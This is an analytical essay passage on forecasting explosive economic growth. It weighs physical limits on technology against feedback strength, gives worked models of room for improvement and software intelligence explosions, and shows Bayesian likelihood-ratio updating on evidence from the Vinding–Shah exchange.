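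Murphy answers by imagining an economy in which half of all activity depends on physical resources and those resources stop growing. If total output still grew tenfold per century, the physical part would shrink to 5 percent of the economy after 100 years and 0.5 percent after 200. Food and energy would become almost free compared with incomes. He finds this absurd because everyone needs food and energy and their supply would be fixed, so one rich person could buy it all and raise the price. He therefore expects their share of the economy to stop falling at some point, and growth to end soon afterwards.

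This is a good reason to doubt that growth could continue for many centuries without more energy. It doesn't show where the share would stop falling, and Murphy calls his 75 percent ceiling on non-physical activity arbitrary. Farming has shrunk to a small share of income in rich countries, although people need food as much as ever. The objection and the answer both matter less for an explosion lasting a decade or two, because energy use could still grow a great deal.

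### The dispute over examples

Some physical limits apply to every technology that does the same job, which weakens Shah's reply that progress comes from new technologies. In lighting, people moved from candles to gas lamps, incandescent bulbs, fluorescent tubes and LEDs. Each new technology gave more light for the same energy, but the same physical limit applies to all of them. Murphy points out that if the long-run trend of a tenfold gain per century continued, lighting would reach that limit before 2100.

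Shah's other objection was that a few exhausted measures prove little about the rest. This objection would fail if some general reason applied to all of them. Energy efficiency is limited for a general reason, since no machine can deliver more energy than it takes in, and the heat-engine formula holds even for engines that nobody has invented yet. But this reason doesn't apply to how much energy people can collect or to what software can do. Shah argued that new ways of generating power could still make the energy sector grow enormously, even if motors and transmission lines never improved again.

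Shah's own examples also need effective limits. One of them was the speed at which people can affordably move matter around the planet. An airliner flies at about 250 metres per second. The effective limit is about 8 kilometres per second, because anything faster close to the Earth's surface will rise away from it unless something holds it down. That leaves room to improve by a factor of about 30, compared with more than a million if the limit were the speed of light. A factor of 30 is still far more than motors or signals have.

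Vinding accepts that many fields still have plenty of room for improvement. But he argues that several very large gains, such as the jump to communication at nearly the speed of light, came close together and coincided with the fastest growth in history. He relies on the economist Robert Gordon, who argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* that many of the key innovations between 1870 and 1970 could happen only once. Vinding thinks another such cluster is less likely now that some measures, such as communication speed, have little room left to improve.

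He also expects the exhausted technologies to hold back the others. Making even a pencil takes tools from many industries, so if only a few of those tools are still improving, the whole process improves slowly. Expanding production could make up for this, but he argues that it becomes more expensive when each new machine is no better than the last. Shah wasn't convinced that efficiency gains are running out.

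To measure how much this matters, we would need to know how much past growth came from technologies now close to their limits. Vinding cites the economist Charles Jones, who attributes most US growth since the 1950s to improvements that can't continue indefinitely, and only about 20 percent to population growth. But one of the main examples of these improvements is correcting wasteful uses of resources, and such gains can run out even when the technologies themselves are nowhere near a physical limit. Jones's figure therefore supports the claim that past growth is hard to repeat, though it doesn't show that physical limits are the reason.

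## How evidence about remaining room should change a forecast

To forecast a growth explosion, we need to know both how far technology can still improve and how strongly each improvement speeds up the next. Even a complete list of physical limits would not be enough to predict whether growth will speed up.

### Two worlds with the same room

In two hypothetical worlds, technology grows by 2 percent a year today and can still improve a trillionfold. Output in both is proportional to the technology level A, which starts at 1. In the accelerating world, the growth rate of technology is 2 percent × A^0.5, so it doubles each time A quadruples. In the slowing world, it is 2 percent × A^(−0.5), so it halves each time A quadruples.

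| Years from now | Technology, accelerating world | Growth, accelerating world | Technology, slowing world | Growth, slowing world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 percent | 1 | 2 percent |
| 50 | 4 | 4 percent | 2.3 | 1.3 percent |
| 90 | 100 | 20 percent | 3.6 | 1.1 percent |
| 93 | 225 | 30 percent | 3.7 | 1.0 percent |

The accelerating world uses up all its room for improvement in just under 100 years, while the slowing world takes about 100 million years. Someone who knew only that technology could improve a trillionfold could not tell which world they were in.

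The worlds differ only in the exponent on A, which is λk − β in the general equation, where λ is the crowding exponent, k the effort response and β the difficulty exponent. When this exponent is negative, extra room only prolongs the slowdown in growth.

### When the ceiling is too low

Now suppose that technology in the accelerating world can never exceed 10 times today's level. If this ceiling has no effect until technology reaches it, growth rises to 6.3 percent after 68 years and then stops. Reaching 30 percent would take a 225-fold improvement in technology, so there is no explosion, even though the feedback is as strong as before.

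Room for improvement is therefore a necessary condition for this kind of explosion, and we can calculate how much is enough. If growth starts at 2 percent, it has to rise 15-fold to reach 30 percent, so

room needed = 15^(1/(λk − β))

| λk − β | Room needed | Years until growth reaches 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9 | 23 |
| 1 | 15 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 225 | 93 |
| 0.25 | 51,000 | 187 |
| 0.1 | 577 billion | 467 |

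With strong feedback, even a fourfold improvement in technology could be enough for a growth explosion. If the feedback is barely strong enough to accelerate growth, an explosion needs so much room that whether technology can improve that far becomes a serious question. So a forecaster needs some estimate of the feedback to judge whether the remaining room is large enough.

The table applies to explosions that come from better technology. An economy that could build machines to do all the work might grow by 30 percent a year without improving its technology. Its room for growth would depend on its supplies of land, energy and materials.

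### Size and length

Above the threshold, extra room makes an explosion larger. In the accelerating world, a ceiling of 1,000 would let growth reach 63 percent a year, and a ceiling of a million would let it reach 2,000 percent. Forethought likewise notes that, for AI, very high limits would allow both an extreme maximum pace of progress and extreme final capabilities.

Extra room has less effect on how long the explosion lasts. With a ceiling of 1,000, growth stays above 30 percent for three and a half years. With a ceiling of a million or a trillion, it stays there for a little under seven years, because growth becomes so fast that the extra room takes hardly any time to use up.

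If something held growth at exactly 30 percent a year, room for improvement would matter much more to how long the explosion lasted. Technology would take about six years to go from 225 times today's level to 1,000 times, and about 79 more to reach a trillion times.

Calculations of how long growth will take to reach a limit usually assume a growth rate, so their results are not evidence about which rate to expect. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) finds that energy use growing by 1 percent a year would take 3,000 years to reach the Sun's entire output. At 15 percent, a rate the paper bases on AI infrastructure, it would take 200 years.

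### Returns near a limit

Technological progress would probably slow before it reached a limit. As the limit approaches, fewer improvements remain and each tends to add less, so the returns to research fall. Limited room could therefore affect whether growth accelerates, as well as how far it goes.

The idea-production equation leaves this out. Its difficulty exponent β stays the same however advanced technology becomes, so progress can slow down but never has to stop. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that this is only a byproduct of the equation's simple form. He suggests subtracting a term that starts out tiny and eventually cancels all further progress. Applied to the accelerating world with a ceiling of M, one version of his correction gives

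growth rate = 2 percent × A^0.5 × [1 − (A/M)^1.5]

With a ceiling of 10, growth now peaks at 3 percent a year, when technology is about four times as advanced as today. For growth to reach 30 percent, technology would need room to improve about 1,000-fold, compared with 225-fold when the ceiling takes effect all at once. The thresholds in the table are therefore minimums.

We can also use the correction to test whether a nearby ceiling caused the slowdown since the 1960s. Vinding suggests adding a limiting factor to Roodman's model, because finite potential means growth must peak at some point. If we add Ord's correction to Roodman's equation, growth peaks when world output is about 42 percent of its maximum. A peak in the 1960s would then mean that output could never exceed about 2.4 times its level at the time. But by Vinding's count, output has doubled three times since 1965, so a ceiling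 of this kind can't explain the slowdown. A limit that takes effect more gradually could explain it, and so could a high β with no ceiling.

For AI software on fixed hardware, progress accelerates only while r is above 1. Suppose r starts at 1.5, falls by the same amount with each order of magnitude of progress and reaches zero at the limit. If software can improve by 12 orders of magnitude, r falls to 1 after 4 of them, and the acceleration ends with software 10,000 times as efficient as today. If software can improve by only 6, the acceleration ends after 2, with software 100 times as efficient. If r starts at 0.8, progress doesn't accelerate in either case.

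Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, run a simulation many times with different values for several uncertain quantities, including the distance to the limit. To estimate that distance, they asked people how software might become more efficient than the brain and had them guess the size of the gains. Reviewers then checked the results, and one pointed out that there could be further fundamental improvements.

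One of the two authors later agreed, in an online discussion, that the distance to the limit is far more uncertain than their simulation assumes. He thought a much wider range would make really dramatic explosions more likely. We would expect this if this distance mainly affects an explosion's size. In the example above, doubling the room from 6 orders of magnitude to 12 made the acceleration go 100 times as far, but didn't change the value of r needed to start it.

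Measuring r directly also makes evidence about limits less important. If software were already close enough to its limit to reduce returns, today's r would be lower. Once we know r, the distance to the limit is mainly useful for predicting how soon r will fall further.

Ord warns that returns measured over a limited range can't show whether growth is heading for infinity, because returns might rise or fall later. A forecast of 30 percent growth is less exposed to this problem, since it depends only on returns up to that point. But existing estimates of these returns, r, come from past progress, while the forecast depends on future returns. Ord suggests also looking at how returns have changed over time. A steady fall in r would be a sign that a limit is getting close.

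### Limits on speed

A technology with vast room for improvement may still have no way to improve quickly. Ord points to the generation time, which is how long one round of a feedback loop takes, such as an AI system designing and training its successor. If each round takes at least a year and improves technology by 20 percent, growth can't exceed 20 percent a year, however much room remains. If people and machines could shorten each round to six months, growth could reach 44 percent a year.

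Ord says generation times range from decades (inventing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips) to seconds (rewriting the software that surrounds an AI model). He thinks the very short loops affect too little of the research process to produce much improvement on their own. He also thinks it very unlikely that anyone could shorten generation times to almost nothing.

On one path he finds plausible, growth starts at the pace of human research and accelerates as AI takes over and shortens each round of research. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth holds at a fast, steady rate until it levels off near the ceiling. The acceleration ends long before the room for improvement runs out, so whether world output grows by 30 percent a year depends on that steady rate.

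Shah's view of AI is similar in some ways. He expects improving software to generate many innovations and so produce an explosion, at least until the possible gains in software efficiency run out.

### Room in one technology and in the whole economy

The thresholds above refer to the technology level of the whole economy, while most estimates of room for improvement cover a single technology. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in AI software raises the economy's technology level by 0.05 percent. A trillionfold improvement in software would then raise that level only about fourfold, far short of the 225-fold improvement that growth of 30 percent requires in the accelerating world.

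A trillionfold improvement in software would be enough only if each 1 percent gain raised the economy's technology level by about 0.2 percent. The effect might be that large if AI did much of the world's work. But if machines, materials or human decisions limited the rest of the economy, the effect would probably shrink as software improved faster than everything else.

The choice of measure can also make the remaining room look too small. One of Ord's examples is a system that makes fewer and fewer mistakes. The share of tasks it gets right can't exceed 100 percent, so a system at 99 percent seems to have almost no room left, but the average time between its mistakes has no upper limit. Both measures describe the same progress, so a forecaster has to ask which better predicts what the system adds to output. If a single mistake ruins a month of work, the time between mistakes may be the better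 predictor.

### Updating by likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far a finding should move a forecast. It uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 30 percent chance of an explosion means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the finding if an explosion is coming, divided by its probability if no explosion is coming. A ratio of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged.

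Some technologies, such as electric motors, already work almost perfectly. Someone who expects no explosion might have given a 0.9 chance that a list of such technologies could be made. Someone who expects an explosion might have given 0.8, since old technologies can be nearly perfect while new ones drive growth. Multiplying the prior odds of an explosion, 0.43, by the ratio 0.8/0.9 gives odds of 0.38, or a probability of about 28 percent.

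The table compares this list with two other possible findings. The probabilities in the middle columns are illustrative. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, 30 percent is also the chance that Davidson tentatively gave to explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by an explosion by 2100 at about 50 percent, so the last column starts from that figure.

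| Finding | Probability if an explosion is coming | Probability if not | Forecast starting from 30 percent | Forecast starting from 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of near-perfect technologies | 0.8 | 0.9 | 28 percent | 47 percent |
| An irreplaceable input near its limit | 0.05 | 0.3 | 7 percent | 14 percent |
| Proof of vast room | 1 | 0.8 | 35 percent | 56 percent |

An irreplaceable input is one that the whole economy needs and that nobody can replace or quickly produce more of. If such an input is near its limit, a growth explosion would be very hard to achieve, so its forecast probability should fall sharply. It shouldn't fall to zero, because we might be wrong that the input is irreplaceable.

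Proof of vast room should change the forecast much less. An explosion driven by better technology needs enough room, so we would be certain to find vast room if such an explosion were coming. But we would also be quite likely to find it if none were coming, because a world can have vast room and weak feedback. If the probability of vast room without an explosion is 0.8, proof of it raises the forecast from 30 to about 35 percent. A probability of 0.3 would raise it to 59 percent, but 0.8 looks more reasonable given how far software and chips seem to be from their limits.

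With these numbers, a forecaster who gives a growth explosion a 30 percent chance already gives vast room an 86 percent chance (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.8). Learning that there is vast room would raise the forecast only to about 35 percent (0.3 / 0.86), while learning that there is too little would lower it to zero. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible forecasts average 30 percent.

If strong feedback were the only other condition, and were independent of room, the same forecaster would have to give strong feedback a 35 percent chance. Proof of it would then raise the forecast from 30 percent to 86 percent. Because the forecaster was much less sure about feedback than about room, evidence about feedback would be much more informative.

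### How someone found the examples

A finding's likelihood ratio also depends on how someone came across it. The world has many thousands of technologies, so anyone who searches for near-perfect ones will find enough for a list whether or not an explosion is coming. This is the main reason Shah was right to give little weight to individual examples.

A random sample would be much stronger evidence. Suppose 30 percent of important technologies would be near their limits if an explosion were coming, and 50 percent if not. Somebody picks ten important technologies at random and finds that six are near their limits. The likelihood ratio is

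(0.3^6 × 0.7^4) / 0.5^10 = 0.18

The forecast falls from 30 percent to about 7 percent. A list of six hand-picked examples might hardly move the forecast, even if it contained exactly the same technologies. The same goes for lists of technologies with enormous room for improvement, such as Shah's examples of fusion power and the transport of matter.

No one in the exchange between Vinding and Shah had such a sample. Taking one would be difficult, because someone would have to decide what counts as a technology and how to weight each by its importance to growth.

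### The observer in the year 0

Besides listing examples, Vinding counts the cluster of unrepeatable gains in the twentieth century as modest evidence against an explosion. Shah replied that an observer in the year 0 could have said the same about agriculture, cities and trade, yet growth later rose more than tenfold.

Shah's reply implies that we should expect to see past gains that can't be repeated whether or not growth is about to accelerate. If so, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and this observation alone should leave the forecast near 30 percent.

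The reply doesn't show that the reasoning always fails. Someone who used it in the 1960s to predict that growth would not rise any further would have been right so far. If people could have made an argument equally well in the year 0 and in 1965, we can't use it to tell which of the two our own time resembles. We need evidence that an observer could have seen in one period but not in the other.

Vinding offered two such differences: the speed of communication has reached an ultimate limit, and growth has declined since the 1960s.

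The speed-of-light limit on communication should change a forecast only a little, because once people could send signals by electricity, communication was going to approach that speed whatever happened to growth afterwards. The limit does mean that faster signals can't drive another boom, but how much this matters depends on how much of the earlier boom came from faster signals, which neither Vinding nor Shah estimated.

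The decline in growth is better evidence, though it doesn't perfectly distinguish the periods. An observer in the year 1000 could also have looked back on a long stagnation and would have been wrong to expect it to last. But output barely grew during that stagnation, whereas it doubled three times during the recent slowdown. Research effort was also rising during the slowdown, which is direct evidence against Shah's model, at least while people do the research.

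Vinding's answer therefore depends mostly on the slowdown in growth. A forecaster who has already lowered the estimate because of that slowdown should lower it only slightly further to account for past gains that can't be repeated.

### One cause, three signs

Vinding cites several pieces of evidence, including falling growth rates, fewer innovations per head and slower progress in hardware. He considers each one weak but thinks that together they make an explosion look rather unlikely. Weak pieces of evidence add up only to the extent that they are independent, and Vinding acknowledges that his are closely related. For example, innovations per head may have fallen because people had already made the most important innovations.

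Suppose three signs of slowdown are each twice as likely to appear if no explosion is coming as if one is. If we first give an explosion a 30 percent chance, the odds against it are 70 to 30, or about 2.3 to 1. Seeing one sign doubles those odds to about 4.7 to 1, which lowers the forecast to 18 percent. If we saw all three and treated them as independent, we would multiply the original odds by 8 and lower the forecast to 5 percent.

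But suppose the three signs have the same cause, such as ideas becoming harder to find. Once we have seen one of them, we expect the others whether or not an explosion is coming. The second might then multiply the odds against an explosion by only 1.1 and the third by 1.05. Together, the three signs would multiply the odds against by 2.3 instead of 8, and the forecast would be about 16 percent.

This overlap appears in the US figures. Of the 41-fold fall in innovation per researcher, a factor of about 1.8 comes from slower productivity growth, so anyone who counts both the fall and the slowdown counts that factor twice.

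People who expect an explosion can make the same mistake. Erdil and Besiroglu stress that many kinds of growth model predict explosive growth once AI can replace human labour. This agreement means the result doesn't depend on one model's details, but the models all assume that machines can replace workers across most or all of the economy. If that assumption is wrong, all the models will be wrong. Erdil and Besiroglu also warn that such forecasts use the models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

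A forecaster could avoid double counting by working from causes, first estimating λk − β from all the evidence about research and productivity together, then judging how likely an explosion is for each plausible value. New evidence would matter only if it changed that estimate.

### Which findings should move a forecast

Evidence about feedback should change a forecast most. Tadepalli calculated that learning how fast AI software is becoming more efficient would resolve 45 percent of the uncertainty about a software explosion on fixed hardware, while learning all the other inputs together would resolve 24 percent. If efficiency progress turned out to be in the fastest fifth of the simulated range, the chance of a software explosion would rise from 49 to 85 percent, a likelihood ratio of about 6. The model has no ceiling on technology, so these results don't depend on how much room for improvement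 remains. A forecast of world output should change less, since a software explosion might not spread to the rest of the economy.

Evidence about speed could also matter a lot. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times. If these times kept falling, fast growth would become more plausible, and if they stopped falling, the acceleration might be near its end. For the physical economy, a forecaster would want to know how quickly robots and factories could produce more robots and factories.

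An irreplaceable input near its limit would matter just as much, but Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who argue from physical limits or fixed inputs rarely calculate how much growth those limits allow. To be convincing, they would have to show how much the input could still increase, how quickly, and how far output could grow without more of it.

More examples of near-perfect technologies, or more proof that software or chips have vast room for improvement, should change a forecast very little. Another year of world growth near 3 percent should also change it very little, as long as people still do most of the research.

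Some discoveries about limits should not change the probability of an explosion. If growth would pass 30 percent after a 225-fold improvement in technology, that probability is the same whether the ceiling is a billion or a quadrillion times today's level. The number of atoms in the galaxy is also far too remote a limit to affect whether growth speeds up this century.
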